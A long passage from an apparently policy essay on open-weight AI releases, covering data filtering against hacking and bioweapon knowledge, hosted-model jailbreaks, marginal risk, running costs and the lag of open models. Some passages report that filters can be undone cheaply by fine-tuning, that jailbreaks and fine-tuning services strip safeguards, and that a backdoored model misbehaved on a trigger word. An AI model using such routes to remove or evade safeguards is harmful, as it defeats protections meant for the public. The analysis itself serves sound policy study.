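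Moonshot tried the first approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the paper of the same name (Maier, 2026). During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security-related text in the data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

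Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and gave the model three attempts to exploit each one. The version without the cuts succeeded in 90.5% of tasks and the released version in 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier Kimi K3 had succeeded in 33.3%.

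The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3's, so they removed only about a sixth of the gain (9.5 points). Most of the gain probably came from better general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The comparison also does not measure how much work it would take to train the missing skill back into the published model.

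O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied that question in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, they tried to produce a model that had never learned facts related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms, then either removed them or passed them to a small model that judged their content. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about the targeted topics (the questions themselves were harmless) and just as well on everything else.

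The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 300 million tokens of training on relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore removes a model's knowledge of a subject but much less of its ability to reason about it.

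Despite the "more than ten times" figure, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data and the necessary skill could undo this filter with less than $100 of computing. They also ran their own experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins. Biologists use these models in research, and developers usually publish them with open weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and left proteins from viruses out of some of the training data.

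In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, predictions improved for both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models made 99% of that progress on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. The filter was therefore selective, and it worked better in larger models, although most of the effect came from a single family of viruses. Further training, however, restored the lost performance at every size, for at most about $80 even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging for much larger models, but nobody can safely extrapolate the trend from 3 billion weights to 3 trillion.

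*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes beyond filtering by alternating ordinary training steps with steps in the opposite direction for an unwanted subject, so that the model becomes actively worse at it. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Bringing a 1-billion-weight model's medical knowledge up to that of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The $80 figure comes from a different model, so the two results can't simply be multiplied, but even 20 times $80 is only $1,600, which might deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

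Filtering also works better for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science can have a lasting effect, while removing examples of a narrower behaviour, such as rudeness, does not. They regard hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This may be another reason Moonshot's cuts had a modest effect. A developer also may not find out that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites evidence that unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that removes whole documents also throws away good text. Filtering out individual tokens is one way to lose less of it.

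### Misuse of hosted models

Hosted models can also be misused, so a critic of the third premise can question how effective a host's controls are. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. According to NTIA, users can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards through the provider's fine-tuning service. The intrusion at Hugging Face began inside a company that had kept its weights private.

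The usual reply is that a host, unlike the developer of a downloaded model, can still act after a jailbreak succeeds. Anthropic, for example, says it tries to make jailbreaks narrow or hard for attackers to find, and relies on monitoring to catch those that succeed.

The reply is sound, but it depends on the host noticing the problem and wanting to fix it. The host also cannot take back output that a user already has, such as written instructions, just as a developer cannot take back downloaded weights. The host has a greater advantage against misuse that needs the model repeatedly, such as a hacking campaign that takes thousands of steps, because cutting off access can stop the campaign partway through.

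### Marginal risk

Deciding whether to publish a particular model requires an estimate of how much difference its release would make. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater when the model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models.
3. It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

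NTIA applies the same conditions to benefits. It also warned in 2024 that benefits are hard to assess in time, because researchers mostly study models after release. Kimi K3 was an exception, because the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking abilities in the eleven days before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their joint evaluation, and TechInformed reports some of the results. In one test, models tried to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network without human help. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

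The first condition concerns what publishing the weights added to hosted access. Anyone could already use Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers, and stronger closed models were also available. Publishing the weights on July 27 freed attackers from monitoring and bans, and ensured that nobody could take the model away from them. How much this helps attackers depends on how many of them those controls had been stopping, which the test did not measure. It could help a lot in a campaign of many steps.

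Kimi K3 probably meets the second condition. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a target and initial access, whereas a search engine can only explain how an attack works. UK AISI cautions that its simulated networks lack active defenders, so the advantage over older tools may be smaller in practice.

Under the third condition, Kimi K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The marginal risk is the difference between reaching step 11 and reaching step 17. This difference is larger than it may seem, because later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge, but it is much smaller than Kimi K3's whole ability. The benefits are also smaller, because Hugging Face had already analysed its intrusion with GLM-5.2, and defenders gained from Kimi K3 only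 what it could do better.

The third condition also makes Moonshot's later cuts look more reasonable. By October, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was available as an open model, and Constantin reports that it scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. The cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81%, which put it below V4.1-Flash instead of above it. On that test, a modest reduction was enough to meet Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models could do.

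The same numbers show a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk alone. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on this test, so the best score among these open models rose by more than 50 points between July and October. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and a developer that stays just below the latest public model can always say that its release adds no marginal risk. A series of such releases can spread a dangerous ability widely even though few of them look important at the time. NTIA anticipated part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more.

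## What the weights alone do not provide

A new release raises the baseline only if people can run the model, and a weights file does nothing by itself. The fourth premise is that everything else a holder needs is easier to obtain than the weights. To use a model, a holder mainly needs a computer with enough memory, some software, and the money to keep the computer running. The premise is weaker for someone who wants to understand a model or compete with its developer, because they need other things.

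### Memory and machines

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculating. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights themselves, so

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 × 1.2

The table applies this to four open-weight models. The figures in the last column are based on assumed rents of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, which has 80 GB of memory, and $3 an hour for the newer H200, which has 141 GB. Rents change with demand, so these figures are only a rough guide.

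| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory | Machine | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 | 4.8 GB | A laptop | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 | 19 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB | None, for someone who owns one |
| Olmo 3 Think | 32 billion | 16 | 77 GB | One H100 | $48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 4 | 600 GB | Five H200s | $360 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 8 | 1.2 TB | Nine H200s | $648 |
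| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.7 TB | Twelve H200s | $864 |

Buying the chips costs far more at the start. Solaiman and colleagues put an H200 at about $32,000 in early 2025, so nine would have cost about $288,000, not counting servers, electricity and staff.

The largest models need so much memory partly because of their design. *Kimi K2.6*, by ThakiCloud, explains that the model divides its layers into experts and uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Each token therefore takes about as much calculation as it would in an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. But the next token may need different experts, so all the weights have to stay in memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives similar proportions for the newer model, which uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token.

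Long texts require more memory, because the model keeps a record of what it has already processed. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, Solaiman and colleagues calculate that this record takes up another 123 GB at the greatest length the model can handle. Stronger compression reduces the memory needed. quochuydev's *Kimi K2.5* lists a version of an earlier trillion-weight model at 1.8 bits per weight, which takes up about 247 GB. With the extra 20% it would need about 296 GB, or three H200s, though rounding the weights this heavily usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

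These sums support the premise for small and medium models. A person could rent one H100 for a year to run Olmo 3 Think for $17,520, less than 1% of the cost of the chip time used to train its base model. Renting nine H200s for a year would cost about $237,000, which most individuals could not afford but is still far below the $5.6 million of chip time that DeepSeek reported for V3, a smaller model than Kimi K2.6. Someone who needs a trillion-weight model for one afternoon can also rent the chips for just that long, whereas a developer has to complete the training before the model is usable.

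More expensive hardware can run better models as well as larger ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a common index to compare the best open-weight model that fits on each type of machine. In September 2026, the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. A person with one chip can therefore run a working model, but not the one that governments worry about most.

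### Paying a host

Most people who want to use a very large open-weight model will pay a company that already runs it. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Northflank (2026), a cloud company. Renting twelve H200s costs $864 a day, which would buy 58 million output tokens at that price. A machine that handles one conversation at 100 tokens per second produces fewer than nine million tokens a day, so renting the chips is cheaper only for someone who keeps them running many conversations at once.

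Twelve chips are also close to the minimum. Northflank reports that Moonshot recommended 64 or more. At $3 an hour each, 64 chips would cost about $4,600 a day, the price of 307 million output tokens. Hosts can charge less than a private user would pay to run the model because they spread the cost of the chips over many customers.

Someone who uses a model through a host gives up part of what makes weights special, because the host has the same controls as the developer of a closed model. But once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can become a host, so a customer whom one host turns away can try another. In early 2025, for example, several other companies offered Llama 3.1 405B through programming interfaces, although Solaiman and colleagues list none from Meta itself. For the largest models, publication therefore gives most people a choice of hosts, while only organisations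 with a substantial budget can run private copies.

### Release and access

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2, treats these costs as part of a more general distinction between release, which makes a component available, and access, which means that a person can use it. Solaiman and colleagues argue that debates about openness have focused on release, although access "more concretely determines outcomes".

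They divide access into three parts. Resourcing covers the chips, storage and money a person needs. Technical usability covers skill, interfaces, software libraries and the terms of the licence. Utility depends on whether the model does what the person needs, for example in their own language or with a text as long as theirs. An open model can still fail on any of these. Someone who speaks only Zulu gets little from a free model that handles only English, even if they have enough chips to run it.

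The same distinction applies to other components. Published training code can be impossible to run if it depends on a library that only the developer has. A dataset is useful only to someone who can store it, though that is often fairly easy. The Pile, a well-known collection of training text, takes up about 1.3 TB.

Each improvement in access helps harmless and malicious users alike. An easy interface lets a doctor or a criminal with no training in programming use a model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that this is also true of closed models, some of which are much easier to use than any open-weight model. A closed model with a free website can reach more people in a week than an open-weight model that needs twelve H200 GPUs, so the number of people who could download a model's weights is a poor measure of how far a capability has spread.

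This is a serious qualification to the argument for singling out weights, but its force is limited because other people usually supply much of what is missing after a developer publishes the weights. Within about two weeks of the LLaMA leak, volunteers had compressed the model to run on a laptop and others had published cheap ways to fine-tune it, none of which required the developer's help or approval. When a developer keeps the weights closed, outsiders can only train a new model or steal the file.

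### Software around the model

A model's performance also depends on the software that runs it, which a weights file doesn't include. The clearest measurements of this come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, and then win it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs models in two setups. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model writes as it plays. The adapted setup also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

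ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the results for two later models.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Each row describes a single model, so the gaps of 30 to 48 points come from the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this as "Same weights, different scaffolding, different score." The setup can also change which model scores highest. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Astra gets a perfect score on the adapted setup.

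The amount of reasoning a model does also affects its performance, but how much depends on the software around it. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% when ARC Prize set it to a medium amount of reasoning and 62.7% at the maximum. The maximum setting also cost less, at $26,098 for the whole test compared with $48,090, because the model needed fewer moves to win. On the adapted setup, every score was between 98.4% and 99.9% across the same range of reasoning levels, so better software raised the score more than extra reasoning did.

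These are all closed models, but the lesson applies to open-weight ones. Good surrounding software is much easier to obtain than a set of weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the company turned on two settings, one to retain reasoning and one to condense long conversations. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol won all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can see all its reasoning and keep as much of it as they like. Other people also publish such software. Faisal reports that every winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 contests is open source and can run offline, including one that scored 72.56% in the ARC-AGI-3 contest.

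This supports the fourth premise, but it makes the effect of a release harder to predict. The developer and outside testers test a model with the software available at the time. If somebody writes better software six months later, everyone who kept a copy of the weights can use it, and an ability that looked harmless in the original tests may no longer be harmless. A host could respond by changing what it allows, but this would not affect copies already downloaded, and for those the estimate of marginal risk made before release would have been too low.

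### When running costs outweigh training costs

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025), a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes the most developed argument that weights will matter less in future. Ord notes that for years developers improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more data. More recently, they have also improved results by letting a model calculate for longer on each task, which takes more inference compute. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute on a task can help as much as using three to ten times as much compute in pre-training.

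He then considers a future in which training compute levels off at about the amount used to train GPT-5 while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. Most of the cost of a capability would then come from running the model. Someone who downloads or steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every run. The weights would therefore be "less concerning from a capability proliferation perspective", and also less useful to honest users.

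Suppose a model cost $100 million to train. Comparing what a person pays to run it with what they would pay to train and run an equivalent shows where the argument works.

| Number of tasks | Cost per task | Total running cost | Share of the full cost that free weights save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | $1 million | 99% |
| 1 million | $100 | $100 million | 50% |
| 100 | $100 | $10,000 | 99.99% |

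The second row is Ord's case. When each task becomes a hundred times more expensive, free weights save a large user only half the total instead of nearly all of it. The third row is an exception he recognises. A person who needs excellent results on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, can afford heavy inference for them. More inference could even make such misuse easier, because a weaker model could reach the required level if run for long enough. In Ord's illustration, a model might match one trained with 1,000 times more compute by using 10,000 times more inference compute. His argument therefore reduces concern about large-scale use, such as replacing thousands of workers, much more than concern about a single catastrophic act.

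Falling prices also weaken it. Mozilla finds that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a task could use a hundred times as much compute for no more than its original cost. But prices don't fall reliably. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla identifies as the first increase in the list price of an open model. The 60-fold drop is also for a fixed level of ability. People who want the newest abilities may keep paying high prices, because developers can spend each saving on longer reasoning.

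Ord mentions two further points that count against his conclusion. Extra inference often stops helping eventually, so a weak model can't always catch up with a strong one by running longer. Someone who wants the strongest results still needs the best weights. Inference also doesn't require one enormous data centre. Many companies can provide it from many places, which Ord expects to make identity checks and export controls on chips less effective. A government would then find it hard to keep someone who has the weights from getting the computing to run them, although that computing would be expensive.

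Training compute has not obviously levelled off since Ord wrote, either. Moonshot's models grew from 1 trillion weights in Kimi K2.6 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, and larger models generally take more compute to train. Ord claimed only that heavier inference would "somewhat" reduce the importance of open weights, which seems right. Heavier inference would change who benefits most from a release, favouring people who can pay for more running time.

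### How many people use open-weight models

Many people use open-weight models, which suggests that the missing hardware and skills are not a severe obstacle. Downloads are the crudest measure of use. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone gets more than 3 million a month. Such figures overstate the number of users, since one company's software may download the same file every time it starts. Derivatives, which are models built from other models, are a better sign of serious use because someone had to work on each one. Alibaba counted more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models in 2025, though many probably have hardly any users.

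Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to models from many providers, gives some evidence of which models people use. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly requests on August 3, 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens that month had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. These figures do not show that open-weight models have most of the market, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models and prices, and its data leaves out the many people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The figures cover hosted use, so they support the view that open-weight models spread largely through companies that run them for others.

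Mozilla's survey with the research firm SlashData found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, blames the available tools rather than the models' abilities, and its data mostly support this. Only 17% of respondents complained of poor performance, while 24% named maintenance and 23% named the difficulty of deployment. The most common complaint was the cost of computing, at 27%, but people who had given up on open models did not name it much more often than those who had stayed. The two groups differed mainly in how often they named the practical problems of running a model day to day.

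The most detailed account of use inside companies comes from politicians who oppose it. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It covers the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that the companies used the models to help customers, write code and take inventory.

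According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and other running costs. It estimated that replacing one model that is part of a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one.

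The chairs want Congress to act, so they have a reason to stress how far these models have spread, but the figures come from the companies and are good evidence for the fourth premise. Businesses with ordinary engineering teams found the computers, wrote the software and put the models to work without the developers' help. The committees conclude that companies chose the models for their price, the freedom to customise them and performance close to that of the best closed models. They also found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products. Sales figures don't measure this use either when users pay the developer nothing.

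### The dispute over what "open source" requires

Airbnb did all this without Qwen's training data, which Alibaba does not publish. People have disagreed for years about whether a model released without its training data should be called "open source." The disagreement is about what people should be able to do with a model besides use it.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make these freedoms real, the developer has to provide three things:

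1. the weights,
2. the full code for preparing the data, training the model and running it,
3. enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item requires a developer to describe all of the data but not to release it. The description must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and where others can find or buy any that is available to them. The developer may withhold data that it can't legally share.

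Critics in the free software movement objected that this concedes too much. Programmers read and edit an ordinary program's source code, and a computer turns that code into the finished program. The critics argue that training data is a model's equivalent of source code, so someone who has only a description of the data can't properly study or rebuild the model. The Free Software Foundation said in 2024 that it would not call a machine learning application free unless its training data was also free. It accepted that a developer could have good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records, but thought that the application still shouldn't be called free.

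OSI replied that a full data requirement would rule out most useful systems. Privacy law protects medical records, and copyright rules differ between countries, so a dataset that is legal to share in one may be illegal to share in another. OSI's supporters add that the comparison with source code is imperfect. It is hard to change a finished program without its source, but developers routinely change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which doesn't require the original data.

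Both comparisons are partly right. People can add or adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, so the weights are an editable form of the model for that purpose. But fine-tuning does not let them remove one source of text from the training data and see what changes. For that they would need the data and enough money to retrain the model, and few critics of the definition have that much money. The G7's labels of May 2026 leave the dispute open by putting models with fully open data in a separate category.

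Most well-known developers do not meet even OSI's milder requirement. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the "data recipe" that OSI asks for. (Mozilla prints the ten points of OSI's older definition for software beside this finding, but those points do not mention training data, so the requirement must come from the definition for AI.) The finding covers only the best-known models. The Allen Institute published the data and code for Olmo 3, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Kimi K3 is more typical. NVIDIA, which offers the model to its own customers, lists as undisclosed the size of the model's training data, how Moonshot collected it and which datasets were used in pre-training.

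### What auditors and researchers need

The missing data matters little to someone who wants a chatbot, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to find out why a model behaves as it does. A model that does well on a mathematics test may be good at mathematics, or it may have seen the questions in training. Researchers could not settle this for the Qwen model that improved after they trained just thirteen numbers, because they had the weights but not the data. A publisher who suspects that a developer trained on its books has a similar problem. If the model recites a passage, that is strong evidence that the passage was in the data, but a failure to recite it proves very little.

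Security is a harder case. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. The danger exists whatever the developer's nationality, since Betley and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. An auditor with the weights can try millions of prompts without finding the word, while one with the training data could search it for odd patterns. But inspecting the data can also fail, as it would have with the harmless-looking numbers that made GPT-4.1 misaligned. A thorough audit therefore needs both the data and the weights.

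Solaiman and colleagues note that research into a model's inner workings often requires the weights. Such research can usually be done without the training data. Repeating the training depends on the data instead, and the makers of OpenLLaMA could start only once they had a reconstruction of Meta's training data.

### Who owns the computers

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West criticize the attention to weights on different grounds in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that a model with open weights, data and code allows some outside scrutiny and lets people build on it, but they dispute the further claim that openness makes the AI industry more democratic or competitive.

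Widder, Whittaker and West look at what it takes to build and run a large model: computing power, data, people to label and check the data, and software frameworks. A few large companies control most of the computing power, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips and the programming tools for them. The two best-known frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. Publishing such tools, or a model's weights, can strengthen the company that does it, because outsiders then make improvements that fit its own systems. The three researchers conclude that openness alone does not make power in AI less concentrated, and that companies use the language of openness to win favourable regulation.

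Much of the evidence since then fits their account. The people who adapted LLaMA did not go on to train the strongest models. Kimi K3 needs a cluster of expensive chips, so whoever rents out those chips earns money from the model even when its developer earns nothing. If Ord is right that results will increasingly depend on running time, owners of computing power will become even more important. The House committees describe a similar worry about China, where state support lets developers offer models cheaply while other countries come to rely on them. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company that has built products on one version can keep using it but has no guarantee of access to later versions.

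Still, the criticism proves less about weights than it may seem to. Customers of a closed model depend on its developer for both the model and the computers. When a developer publishes the weights, several hosts can run the same model and compete on price, and a customer such as Airbnb can run it itself. After DeepSeek raised its prices in August, its customers could look for another host for its published models, which OpenAI's customers could not do if their prices went up. Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. Developers of closed models therefore lose market power, even if some of it passes to the companies that own the chips. Kapoor and colleagues count the distribution of power among the benefits of open models, by which they mean mainly the power to decide how a model behaves. Widder, Whittaker and West are concerned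 with the power to decide who can build the next model, which open weights do much less to spread.

Which part of an AI system matters most therefore depends on what a person wants to do.

| Purpose | What they most need | What usually stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model, or adapt it | Weights | Chips for the largest models, which a host can provide |
| Study how a model works inside | Weights | Enough chips and skill to experiment |
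| Find out what a model learned from, or why it behaves as it does | Training data, together with the weights | Most developers publish no data |
| Repeat the training | Training data and training code | The cost of the training run |
| Build a better model than the developer's | Compute, skilled staff and algorithmic insights | All three are scarce, and publishing weights supplies none of them |

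The fourth premise holds for the first two rows. Debates over release are mostly about the first row, because a capability spreads when more people can use the model, whether or not they understand it or could have made it themselves.

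## How capabilities spread when the weights stay private

A capability can spread even if the company that first developed it never publishes anything, because people can use any model with the same abilities. The fifth premise of the argument is that no other channel spreads a capability as fully as published weights. One way to test this premise is to measure the time between a closed model's release and the release of a matching model that anyone can download.

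### The lag behind closed models

UK AISI measured this lag for hacking skills in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were within reach of a data analyst, and the hardest suited someone with ten years in cybersecurity. It then compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar success rates. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

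The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Across the two tests, the lag was four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Epoch AI compares models using indexes that each combine many tests. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the hacking index in October 2026, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On the general index, open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of four months. This lag equals 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

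Raschka also uses a general index but measures the lag in days, from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights came out. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag then grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and by December 3 it had reached 93 days. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

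Some of the disagreement between these figures comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that predates Kimi K3, uses 17 tests and sets score thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. It measures the lag as the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, or on very similar ones, which would make their models look better than they are. Part of the difference may also come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions secret, researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

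| Source | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long simulated attack | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, November 4, 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
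| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | The same | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The trend is harder to establish than the current lag. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025, while the LessWrong analysis found that the general lag had grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. They report that the time halved with each era, but three eras give only two halvings. Their method also leaves out whatever closed developers achieved after the breakthrough that opened each era, so the lag could shrink by this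 measure while growing by one that counts every advance.

### What a lag leaves out

All these figures give the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model has now matched, so they do not forecast how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. UK AISI cautions that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

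The comparisons also leave out models that a company has built but not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test was, according to Uren, more capable than anything OpenAI had released. The gap between what closed developers have and what the public can download is therefore longer than any figure in the table.

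A model's lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but it did much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a test by the British and American institutes that used 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models got full control of the target system in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the model's overall lag at six months, partly because he expected it to do better on tests than in practical use.

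Each lag is also the sum of the time a rival needs to build an equivalent model and the time it then takes to publish it. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out and published the weights 12 days later. Even with Kimi K3 to build on, 52 days is very little time to plan, train and test a better model. Moonshot must have begun much of the work before Fable 5.1 was available, so it can't simply have copied that model. People disagree about how companies like Moonshot stay so close behind.

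### How distillation works

The most disputed explanation is distillation. In the original technique, described by Google researchers in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the Olmo models, explains in his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with a closed model because its programming interface doesn't reveal the information they would need. Instead, they train the student on text the teacher generates.

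1. The developer collects prompts on the subjects it wants to improve, perhaps a million of them.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, if possible with the step-by-step reasoning behind them, which providers usually hide.
3. It throws out the poor answers.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining text, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning.

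A developer can also have the stronger model write training tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts.

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own model, R1. Epoch AI's comparison of the results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of advanced science (GPQA) gives an idea of how much capability can transfer this way.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
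|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

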